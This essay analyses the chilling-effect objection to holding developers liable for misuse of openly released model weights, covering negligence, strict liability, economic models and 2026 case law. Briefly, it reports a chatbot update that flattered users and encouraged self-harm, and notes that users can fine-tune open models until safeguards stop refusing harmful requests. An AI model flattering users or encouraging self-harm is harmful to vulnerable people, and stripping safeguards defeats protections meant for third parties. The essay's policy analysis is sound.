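# The chilling-effect objection to liability for open model release

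## What the objection says and what it assumes

The chilling-effect objection is an argument against making AI developers liable when other people do harm with openly released models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when fear of legal consequences puts people off lawful or useful conduct. Opponents of liability argue that if victims or the state could sue over later misuse, many developers would stop publishing models, starting with academics, startups and hobbyists. That would leave the field to a few large companies that keep their models to themselves. The objection became prominent in 2024 in the debate over a California bill, SB 1047, though European governments and analysts had raised versions of it a year earlier, while the EU was drafting its AI Act.

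### Open weights and the people who publish them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A company that keeps the file on its own servers gives users access through an app or a programming interface, and it can see what they ask for. An open-weight release gives users the file itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes a spectrum of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, to releases of weights, code and training data with no restrictions on use. Much of what people call open-source AI is less open than that. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence terms and without the training code. For liability, the important distinction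 is whether the weights are outside the developer's control.

The releaser, meaning the person or body that first publishes a model's weights, may be almost anyone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In 2025 models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals accounted for 38.7% of downloads and those uploaded by companies for 37.0%, with volunteer communities at 9.6%, universities at 9.2% and non-profits at 5.4%. Up to 2022 the companies' share had been 69%. But these are shares of downloads, and many popular uploaders compress or adapt a company's model, so a hobbyist's upload often depends on a company's release. Three such repackaging groups alone drew over 22% of recent downloads.

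Training a model from scratch costs much more. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million. Some non-commercial groups still do it. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open projects, including the National Library of Norway and BigScience. BigScience was a volunteer effort in which more than 1,000 people from 66 countries built the BLOOM model with subsidised time on a French supercomputer. The non-profit EleutherAI released 16 models under the name Pythia in 2023, and a Swiss public initiative has since released its own. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists these and a few others, but cautions that non-profits will struggle to outpace companies at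 training, at least on their own.

Nobody can recall an open model after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and share it.

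After release, people run open models on their own machines, on rented cloud computers or through specialised hosting services. Kapoor and colleagues point out that by default the developer observes none of this use, though a hosting service knows which model it is running and could cooperate. Users can switch off any filter released with the weights. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards by accident. If the releaser finds a flaw and publishes a fix, downstream users (anyone who runs, modifies or builds on the model) can ignore it. So a liability rule that still applies after release would hold the releaser answerable when it can do very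 little about the risk.

### Four kinds of liability

Negligence law already makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, so it needs no new statute. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that careless development, storage or release of a frontier AI system can breach it. A releaser who took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if harm follows. But it is hard to know what reasonable care requires. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care for software developers, and that software companies mostly disclaim liability by contract. Such a disclaimer binds the people who accept it, but ordinarily not a stranger whom a downstream user has harmed.

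Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. Courts apply it to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when carried out with care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and he puts the development of frontier AI in the same category. Testing and safeguards would still lower the chance that a released model causes harm, but they would not give the releaser a defence in court.

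Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. Another Lawfare article traces its strict form to the mid-twentieth century, when judges such as Roger Traynor reasoned that buyers could no longer inspect how mass-produced goods were made. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes the field as a mixture of contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), with negligence among the common claims. In a case that JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* summarises, the parents of a teenager who died in April 2025 sued a chatbot company for defective design and failure to warn, pleading each claim in both strict liability and negligence. It is doubtful whether a file of weights that someone gives away counts as a product. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts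 should develop negligence law instead and borrow a rule from product liability for cases where a model plainly malfunctions.

With statutory penalties, a legislature writes specific duties and the state, rather than a victim, sues over a breach. California's SB 1047 took this approach. According to journalist Timothy Lee's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, in Understanding AI, the July 2024 version would have let the state's attorney general seek fines of up to 10% of the cost of training a model, as well as punitive damages.

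### The argument in four premises

Opponents of liability rarely set the argument out step by step. Put that way, it has four premises:

1. The rule reaches the releaser for harm that other people do with the model.
2. Releasers respond by withholding models, not by taking more care.
3. Small and non-commercial releasers withdraw first.
4. The lost releases are worth more than the harm avoided.

The conclusion is that legislators should drop liability or narrow it, because otherwise it will entrench the large companies already in the market.

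Suppose a university group uses a research grant to train a small language model for a minority language. It posts the weights for free on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. A year later a stranger fine-tunes a copy to write fraudulent bank messages, and several people lose their savings.

Under premise 1, the victims or the state can pursue the university for what the stranger did, but whether they actually can depends on the rule. SB 1047 extended to fine-tuned derivatives, and Lee thought Meta might have had to vouch for versions of Llama it had never seen. But by July 2024 the bill covered only models whose training compute was worth more than $100 million, which leaves the university group far outside it. In an ordinary negligence suit the victims would have to show that the university itself was careless, and negligence law would protect them less readily because they lost money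 and were not injured. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, thought the law put too little liability on developers rather than too much. They expected that if a terrorist caused a pandemic with the help of a model whose safeguards someone had stripped, liability would fall on the unknown person who altered and re-released it and probably not on the original developer, even under the AI Act as then drafted. If they were right, premise 1 is weak under ordinary tort law and strong under a statute that names derivatives. Kapoor and colleagues had the second kind of rule in mind when they called duties over downstream use "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet.

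Premise 2 is the prediction that fear of a lawsuit will lead the group not to publish the model, when it could instead publish it as it is or after more safety work. Lee's reason is that when a law has several readings and some carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer advises the client to play safe. A university's lawyers have even less reason to take the risk, since the release earns the university nothing.

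Still, a careful releaser can take precautions. Casper and colleagues list filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, attacking it with fine-tuning before release, and releasing in stages. One filtering method took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. A separate attempt at filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective. In their view, filtering works best for whole technical domains, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and poorly for general tendencies. Writing a plausible message from a bank is an everyday language skill, so it is hard to see what the group could filter. Premise 2 therefore looks fairly plausible for the university, but less so for a laboratory whose model contains a lot of virology knowledge, because filtering would be a useful precaution there.

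The prediction also depends on what triggers liability. A post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) warns that penalizing developers for letting a model's weights be stolen, without restricting publication, could push developers to publish them, because nobody can steal weights that are already public.

On premise 3, the university group gives up before Meta does because it has no product income, probably no insurance for this, and no lawyers who know the subject. Lee, however, worried that Meta would withhold its largest models and that startups would suffer because they build on them. His claim is that small users would lose their supply, and the download figures make it look like the more important one, since many small publishers adapt a company's model. Small publishers also differ in how much they risk. A hobbyist with few assets, or someone publishing anonymously, has little to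 lose from a court judgment and may carry on anyway. A university is more exposed than either because it has a reputation and assets to protect and no revenue from the release.

Premise 4 compares the minority-language model's benefits with its marginal risk. The benefits go to speakers of the language, researchers and anyone who builds on the model. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what the fraudster could have done with some other model or tool. For a small model among almost two million on Hugging Face, that added harm is close to nothing, so the premise is nearly certain in this case. The example favors the objection, and a more capable model would be a harder test.

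There is little evidence on either the risks or the benefits of such models. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven analyses of misuse and found six incomplete as evidence of marginal risk. Their own preliminary assessment was that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in sexual images of real people made without consent. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, since open models have kept improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also cautions that small, individually acceptable additions of risk can add up over successive releases. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic size of the benefits is "largely undocumented".

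Even if all four premises hold, the entrenchment claim also requires liability to burden open developers more than closed ones. There is good reason to expect this, because a closed company can monitor requests, block users or withdraw a bad version, which helps it both reduce harm and prove that it took care. But closed companies also have the paying customers and the money, which makes them attractive to sue. The effect of open release on competition is also uncertain, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged it likely to increase competition among companies that build applications but found the direction less clear among those that train the underlying models. The premises also do not show that legislators must drop liability altogether. The LawAI post, which concerns leaked weights, suggests pairing strict liability with a safe harbour (protection for developers who meet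 set conditions) or limiting it to the largest developers. Either would partly answer premise 3.

### A strong version and a weak version

People who make the objection do not always distinguish between liability preventing releases and liability only changing them. In the strong version, the university group and others like it never publish. In the weak version, the group spends another term testing, sends the weights only to researchers who identify themselves, or lets a partner university abroad publish them. Premise 4 is much easier to defend in the strong version, where the public never gets the model, than in the weak one, where it may get the model six months later.

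Some of the weak version's effects are already ordinary practice. Longpre and colleagues found that models that require users to accept conditions or share their details first, such as Llama, made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release as a safety measure, so supporters of liability may want the same delays that opponents object to. But restricted release can fail. Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week of the announcement. Because of that leak, a lawyer may tell the university that sharing with a few researchers carries much the same risk as publishing, and then the weak version becomes the strong one.

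Publication abroad affects both sides of premise 4. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. If American releasers withdrew, users in the United States could still download models from elsewhere, so the loss would be smaller than the strong version implies. The fraudster could download them too, so the rule would also prevent less harm.

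## The difference between deterring harm and chilling useful releases

Laws that penalize conduct deter some of it, usually by design. If a company decides not to publish an unsafe model because it fears a lawsuit, it has responded as the legislature hoped. The chilling-effect objection concerns only useful conduct that people give up even though the legislature never meant to stop it.

### What counts as a chilling effect

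The idea comes from American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel rule that made critics of public officials guarantee the truth of everything they said. Justice William Brennan reasoned that such critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

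*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) turned this reasoning into a general theory, which *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) describes as the foundation of the conventional view among lawyers. On Schauer's account, a law chills an activity when fear of punishment, including civil liability, fines and prison, keeps people from taking part in it. He separated "benign deterrence", which stops what the law forbids, from the "invidious chilling" of conduct the law protects. Chilling results from the chance of error, because even people who know their conduct is lawful must allow for a court deciding otherwise.

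The same reasoning applies outside speech. The law professor Louis Kaplow studied how much evidence a court should require before holding someone liable. His model in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011) includes people whose acts are useful as well as people deciding whether to do harm. Lowering the burden of proof deters more harm but also chills more useful acts. His results differ strikingly from those of earlier models that left out the useful acts.

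Strict liability can stop useful conduct even when courts make no mistakes. A court may correctly find that a model caused harm and order the releaser to pay, and the prospect of that judgment may be enough to prevent a release whose benefits exceed its harms. Schauer's definition does not quite fit this case, because the releaser fears the law as written. Opponents of liability for open models worry about both mistaken and correct judgments. A clearer legal standard would help with mistaken judgments but not with correct ones under strict liability.

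American courts treat chilling as a matter of free speech. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, point out that judges hardly ever overturn a law for discouraging the exercise of other constitutional rights. A releaser who wanted to use the doctrine in court would first have to show that publishing weights is speech. The objection to liability for open models is therefore mostly an argument for legislators, who have to decide how much the lost releases matter.

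### The problem of evidence

To show that a law chills something, one has to know what people would have done without it. Kendrick's 2013 paper *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* bases a sceptical argument on this problem. American law often makes liability for harmful speech depend on the speaker's state of mind. The usual justification is that strict liability for false statements would frighten people out of making true ones, so courts protect some false statements. Kendrick accepts the intuition that a greater risk of punishment means less speech, but she doubts that it can be turned into a rule, because courts have to guess how much speech a law has suppressed and how much a particular remedy would bring back.

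Her second point matters most for AI liability. A legislator who believes that strict liability would chill open releases still has to choose between a negligence standard, a cap on damages, an exemption for small developers and no liability. Each would leave some harm uncompensated so that useful releases could go ahead. To choose among them based on the chilling effect, the legislator needs some estimate of how releasers would respond to each.

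Direct tests of chilling effects have given mixed results. In an experiment reported in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*, Bedi (2021) had people write online restaurant reviews under broader or narrower versions of a real platform's speech restriction. The restriction had little or no effect on the reviews' content and at most slightly changed their tone. But a reviewer who breaks a platform's rules risks far less than a defendant in a damages suit. Penney cites studies that do find chilling, mostly from surveillance. In one survey, 28% of the writers who responded said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of being watched.

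Penney also argues that the theory overestimates how much the law deters people. People often do not know the rules, and research on criminal punishment generally finds deterrent effects that are small or hard to detect. There is less research on civil liability. These findings apply less well to a company or university whose lawyers know the rules and weigh the risk of a release. They apply much better to hobbyists, who may never have heard of a liability statute and so would not be deterred by it. Penney expects chilling to be stronger when a threat is more personal. If that is right, a statute aimed at model developers should have more effect than the general law of negligence, which already applies to them.

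### Who gains from an open release

Liability is likely to chill open release because the releaser gives the model away. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outside scrutiny of the models, research, wider adoption and innovation, and power spread beyond a few countries and laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions developers in poorer regions who could not build such systems themselves, and users who run a model on their own devices to keep sensitive data private. Hardly any of these people pay the releaser. The university group with its minority-language model might gain some citations and a better reputation. If a court can make the group pay for harm the model causes, the group bears that cost without receiving most of the benefits.

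Product liability applies to sellers even though they, too, capture only part of the value of their products, since many customers would have paid more than the price. But a seller can raise its price to spread the expected cost of lawsuits over its customers. A developer that releases open weights for free can't recover the cost this way, because if it started charging, users could get the same file from anyone who already had a copy.

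Some releasers gain a lot, however. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, describes companies that publish weights to win developers over to their platform, to push down the price of a competitor's product, or to set a technical standard. Where liability is weak, strangers bear the harm from misuse, so such a company may release more than is good for society. The gap between private and social benefit is therefore a better argument for protecting a university or a volunteer group than for protecting a large platform company.

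### Taking more care and doing less

How much a liability rule chills useful releases depends on which decisions it affects. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the incentives they give to reduce accident losses, and separated how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. For example, a driver can reduce accidents by taking more care, such as keeping to the speed limit and watching the road, or by driving less. According to *Sharing Residual Liability*, an article on the economics of accident law, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

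In the standard model, a person spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the person pays for both the care and the harm, and so chooses that level. Under negligence, courts require that level, and the person meets it because spending less would mean paying damages. If courts set the standard correctly and everyone knows it, both rules produce the same amount of care.

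Even careful drivers sometimes cause accidents. Under strict liability the driver pays for the harm, so each extra trip has a cost that the driver must weigh against its benefit. Under negligence a careful driver owes nothing and the victim bears the loss, so the driver has no legal reason to drive less.

Developers can reduce the risk of harm from open models by filtering the training data, testing the model and releasing in stages, or by publishing fewer models, less capable ones or none. Strict liability makes developers consider the harm that would remain after all precautions when they decide whether to publish. A negligence rule doesn't affect that decision if courts ask only whether the precautions were adequate. If courts also ask whether a reasonable developer would have published the model at all, negligence can deter publication too.

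Courts normally reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this requirement is an error, because a common activity can still be dangerous enough to justify strict liability. If courts keep the requirement, they will have to decide whether to compare a frontier release with the handful of others like it or with the almost two million models on Hugging Face. If they drop it, more releases could face strict liability, including some that mostly benefit people other than the developer.

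### A $50 million release

Suppose that, after the cost of reasonable testing and safeguards, a release is worth $50 million to society, including $2 million to the publisher. Those precautions have cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 1%, so the expected harm to other people is now $10 million. On average, the release leaves society $40 million better off.

Under full strict liability, the publisher compares its own $2 million benefit with $10 million in expected damages and withholds the model, so society loses the $40 million. This happens without any mistake by the publisher or a court, because the publisher is liable for all of the harm while most of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing.

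Under a negligence standard that the publisher knows in advance, it owes nothing if it takes the precautions, so it publishes and keeps its $2 million. The victims are worse off under this rule, because in the 1% of cases where the harm occurs, they lose $1 billion and nobody has to compensate them. A legislator might reasonably decide that $40 million in expected gains does not justify leaving that risk with strangers, or might pay for a compensation fund out of public money. If the standard were unclear, the publisher might withhold the model under negligence too, because it could not tell what care a court would demand.

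Now suppose the model is more capable and the chance of the $1 billion disaster is 20%, even after the precautions. The expected harm is $200 million. Publication would cost society $150 million on balance, so the model should be withheld. Strict liability would lead to that result. So would a negligence rule that let courts find publication itself unreasonable, but a rule confined to precautions would let the release go ahead. Anyone who wants liability to stop the most dangerous releases has to work out which real models resemble this one, which is hard.

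With these benefits, strict liability stops useful releases whenever the expected harm is between $2 million and $50 million. Negligence confined to precautions allows damaging releases whenever the expected harm exceeds $50 million. The range in which strict liability stops useful releases narrows as the publisher keeps more of the benefit. A platform company that gained $15 million from the same release would publish it under strict liability and accept the $10 million in expected damages.

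All of this assumes that the publisher can pay. A company that has only $1 million cannot lose more than that, however large the judgment. If it faces a 20% chance of a ruinous lawsuit, its expected loss is $200,000. That is less than its $2 million gain, so it has a financial reason to publish the model even though society would be better off without it.

### Other reasons for keeping a model closed

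A developer may withhold a model because of the cost of complying with a law, not because it fears being sued. Suppose a statute requires a $3 million outside audit before publication. A developer that stands to gain $2 million from publishing will not go ahead, and society loses about as much as it did under strict liability. Because the developer already knows both sums, a clearer standard of care would not change its decision, but a cheaper audit or a public subsidy might.

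A ban is meant to stop releases directly, whereas Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as an indirect result of government action. If a legislature bans the publication of every model above a certain size, including harmless ones, the ban is too broad, and critics can point to the fault in its text. A ban can also chill releases it does not cover. A developer whose model is just below the limit may withhold it because they are unsure how a regulator will measure its size.

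Commercial withholding is the hardest kind to tell apart from chilling. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists what a company gains by controlling access: subscription revenue, users who depend on the model, data about how they use it, and power over the businesses that build on it. These would be reasons to keep a model closed even if doing so made no one safer and no liability law existed. The company also has a motive to cite legal risk, which shifts the blame to the legislature. This is Kendrick's problem again, because only the company knows what it would have done without the law. Its earlier conduct is a partial check. If it was already keeping its best models closed before anyone proposed the liability rule, the rule probably explains little of what it did afterwards.

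## Uncertain law and large damages as two causes of chilling

The $50 million release went ahead under negligence because the publisher knew what care a court would demand. Real publishers rarely know this, because a judge or jury decides what reasonable care meant only after someone has suffered harm. Before release, a publisher has to guess whether a court would accept its precautions and how much it would owe if the court did not.

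John Calfee and Richard Craswell worked out the standard economic account of this guess in the 1980s. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, discussed the legal applications, and economists often cite a later version, Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. The algebra is easiest to follow in Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission. In terms of care, their model adds the court's verdict to the standard one, and the releaser minimizes

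*x + p(x)q(x)D*

As before, *x* is spending on care and *p* is the chance of harm. *q* is the chance that a court finds the care insufficient, and *D* is the damages. Spending more on care lowers both *p* and *q*. Legal uncertainty raises the releaser's costs through *q*, and large damages raise them through *D*. Because the formula multiplies *q* by *D*, large damages cost a careful releaser nothing if it is sure of winning, and an unpredictable court matters little if damages are small.

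### A release worth $0.5 million

Suppose a publisher would gain $0.5 million from releasing a model that could cause a $100 million harm. Spending $0.2 million on testing would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. This prevents $1 million of expected harm, so the testing is worth the money. Suppose also that the release would bring other people benefits worth several million dollars, so society loses if the publisher withholds the model.

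| What the publisher expects | Testing | Expected damages | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts will accept $0.2 million of testing | $0.2 million | none | $0.2 million | release |
| Courts will reject it half the time; damages of $100 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | withhold |
| Courts will reject it half the time; damages of $50 million | $0.2 million | $0.25 million | $0.45 million | release |

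A publisher that expects courts to condemn an untested release would not benefit from skipping the tests, because its expected damages without them would be $2 million.

A publisher may release a model even if the legal standard is somewhat unclear. With damages of $100 million, it releases the model as long as it puts the chance of an adverse verdict below 30%. If courts reject its testing half the time, it releases as long as damages are below $60 million. The larger the possible harm, the less risk of losing in court the publisher will accept. If the harm were $10 billion and the publisher could pay it, a 0.3% chance of losing would be enough to stop the release.

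Clarifying the standard and halving the damages each make the publisher willing to release the model again, but they treat victims differently. Under the clear standard, a careless publisher still owes the full $100 million, while the victims of a careful one get nothing. With halved damages, the victims of a careful publisher have an even chance of $50 million, but victims can't recover more than that, however reckless the publisher was. A legislator who wants to keep full compensation for carelessness should prefer the clear standard, while one who cares most about victims getting something might prefer halved damages.

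Calfee and Craswell give some support to lower damages. Economists had traditionally advised raising penalties when wrongdoers often escape punishment, by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that damages should instead be less than the harm when courts charge the defendant for the whole harm and uncertainty already leads the defendant to take too much care.

### Too much care and too little

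The direction of the push depends on two effects. Let the damages equal the harm, *h*. At the level of care that is best for society, one more dollar of precautions prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. For the releaser, that dollar changes its total cost by

*1 − q + p q′ h*

where *q′*, a negative number, is the change in the chance of an adverse verdict. The term *1 − q* is the chance of escaping liability. A releaser that expects to escape half the time gains only 50 cents from each dollar of harm it prevents, so it is tempted to take too little care. The other term is the gain from making an adverse verdict less likely, which tempts it to take too much. Excessive care wins when the expected harm that remains, multiplied by the fall in *q*, is larger than the chance of escape.

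Legal uncertainty tends to cause excessive care when the harm that remains after precautions is large and courts broadly agree, so that slightly more care changes the likely verdict. This can happen even if courts err equally often in both directions. Uncertainty tends to cause insufficient care when courts disagree widely, when careless defendants usually escape liability, or when ideal precautions would remove almost all the risk. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), an entry in an encyclopedia of law and economics, concludes that uncertainty generally leads to excessive care unless courts differ very greatly.

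The publisher in the example might therefore respond to legal uncertainty by adding precautions. Suppose an outside audit costs $0.1 million and finds nothing new, but cuts the chance of an adverse verdict from 50% to 10%. The total cost falls from $0.7 million to $0.4 million, and the publisher releases the model. The audit wastes $0.1 million, a much smaller loss to society than never getting the model. Premise 2 of the objection, that releasers withhold models instead of taking more care, requires that no such precaution be available at a price the releaser can afford. That may be common for hobbyists and unfunded projects.

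The opposite effect, too little caution, could be strong for open weights. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which open model the attacker had used, while a company that hosts its own model can log what users do. Suppose a court would therefore hold the publisher liable only 10% of the time without testing and 5% of the time with it. Skipping the tests would then cost $0.2 million in expected damages, while testing would cost $0.25 million including the expected damages that remain, so the publisher releases an untested model. Ramakrishnan notes that the difficulty of proof gives developers a reason to prefer open release to hosting, the reverse of what the chilling-effect objection predicts.

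The formula also assumes that more care always makes an adverse verdict less likely, which is doubtful for testing. A test that uncovers a danger creates a document that victims can use in court, and Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating risks at all. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that people suing OpenAI will demand its internal safety evaluations, but also that companies with well-documented testing will be better placed in court.

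Calfee and Craswell's argument about excessive care assumes that a careless defendant pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Schwartz explains that Kahan and Grady disputed this assumption. In Kahan's example, a fence protects passers-by from cricket balls. Suppose the ideal height is ten feet and a court wrongly requires eleven. If the owner pays only for harm from balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the owner will still build ten feet, because the extra foot costs more than the harm it prevents.

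The publisher does much better under Kahan's rule. Suppose the court wanted further testing that would have cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9%. The publisher would then owe only for that difference, an expected $0.05 million, and would release the model at a total cost of $0.25 million. But Schwartz thinks courts often ignore causation when it is hard to determine, and it would be hard to tell whether another month of testing would have prevented a particular attack. Ramakrishnan adds that judges often require less proof of causation once a victim has strong evidence of negligence. A cautious publisher would therefore plan for full damages.

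Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why uncertainty might affect the decision to publish more than the amount of care. When the law becomes less certain, a company already taking the level of care that is best for it gains little from small adjustments, but the greater chance of punishment directly reduces its payoff. In their view, this is why large, well-advised corporations will accept a less favorable rule if it is clear. The lower payoff is only an annoyance to a company with large revenue, but it may be enough to stop a releaser that earns almost nothing from publication.

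### American law on released weights in 2026

American law gives a releaser little help in estimating *q*, partly because it is unclear whether product liability, with its strict forms, applies. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law cited by the lawyers Berbari and Laws, limits products to tangible personal property distributed commercially. Older decisions accordingly treated software as a service or as information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a case described in the law firm Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025), New Jersey had used a risk-assessment model in releasing a man before trial, and he went on to commit murder. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the product liability claim because the model supplied information and recommendations.

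Courts have since disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is one. In California social media litigation, a federal judge accepted that some design features could count as products, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

Lawyers disagree about what the leading chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot is a product, as does Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as rejecting the company's argument that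 software can never be a product, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left the question open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal that might have resolved the disagreement is unlikely.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. National Law Review predicts that the threshold questions in those suits will reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade. The suits concern a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. Released weights raise the further question of whether anyone distributed them commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability "almost certainly" does not cover a release without commercial motives. If a company published weights to promote its other business, he thinks the law would arguably apply. He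 warns against extending it to non-commercial releases because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could be liable too.

The university group with its minority-language model can therefore worry less about product liability, but negligence still applies to it. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving a model away should not protect the developer from liability, since the old idea that charities could harm people without being liable is discredited. Ramakrishnan agrees that negligence covers free releases unless courts create an exception on policy grounds.

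The law is much less settled on how much care the group must take to guard against misuse by strangers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that liability should apply only to particular applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers have no duty to guard against misuse indefensible, but he also thinks courts may often need to narrow that duty. A releaser who filtered the training data and tested the model against attacks before publication might well have taken reasonable care. The suits against OpenAI are unlikely to confirm this, because much of the argument will be about warnings, monitoring and intervention in live conversations.

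Other suits could change who can sue. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to cover its costs from meritless legal filings that someone prepared with AI help. If claims like this succeed, people who lose money but are not injured, such as the victims of the bank fraud in the university example, will have a better chance against a releaser. So it is as hard to predict who might sue as what a court would require.

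None of this means that a releaser will lose in court. Negligence law has always applied to open releases, and people have kept publishing models. This level of uncertainty evidently does not deter most publishers, many of whom probably think serious harm is so unlikely that how a court would rule hardly matters to them.

### Defence costs, unknown odds and insurance

A releaser that wins in court can still lose money on legal fees. In the $0.5 million example, suppose a harm always brings a lawsuit and defending it costs $10 million. The 1% chance of harm then adds $0.1 million to the releaser's expected costs. Under the clear standard, those costs total $0.3 million and it still publishes, but with halved damages they rise from $0.45 million to $0.55 million and it withholds the model. Defence costs matter more when harms are small and frequent, because defending a lawsuit over a $50,000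 loss can cost more than the loss. As Schwartz notes, a person sues only if the expected award exceeds the cost of suing, so a careful releaser can discourage weak claims entirely.

Ramakrishnan points out that judges can end some negligence suits early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Such rulings would lower defence costs for releasers, but releasers can't count on them until courts have made a few.

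The calculations so far also assume that the publisher is indifferent to risk. The publisher facing an even chance of an adverse verdict has a 1 in 200 chance of owing $100 million, an average cost of $0.5 million. A university might regard that risk as much worse than a certain bill for $0.5 million, because a $100 million judgment could force it to close departments. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to take excessive care. Risk aversion also makes withholding a model more attractive, because a model that stays private cannot lead to a judgment.

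People also tend to dislike a gamble more when they don't know the odds. The publisher assumed that courts would reject its testing half the time, but with so few rulings a lawyer might honestly put the chance anywhere from 10% to 90%. A board would plan for total costs of $0.3 million at 10% and $1.1 million at 90%, so one university could publish and another refuse on the same facts and law. More rulings would help boards estimate their risk, even if some went against releasers.

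Insurance is the usual way to replace a small chance of a ruinous loss with a predictable premium. It doesn't reduce the expected damages, so an insurer would charge the publisher at least $0.5 million to cover a 1 in 200 chance of losing $100 million. But it removes the extra burden of risk. If damages were $50 million, the publisher could afford a premium of up to $0.3 million, which is more than the expected damages of $0.25 million. Liability insurance also matters in the history of vaccines and light aircraft.

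Insurers have begun to withdraw this protection for AI. General liability policies, which cover businesses and institutions for injuries to others, have mostly not mentioned AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. They come from ISO, whose standard forms much of the American insurance industry uses. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to the part of the policy for products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which is wide enough to include almost any language model. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader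 "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI in policies for directors and officers, professional errors, and fiduciary liability.

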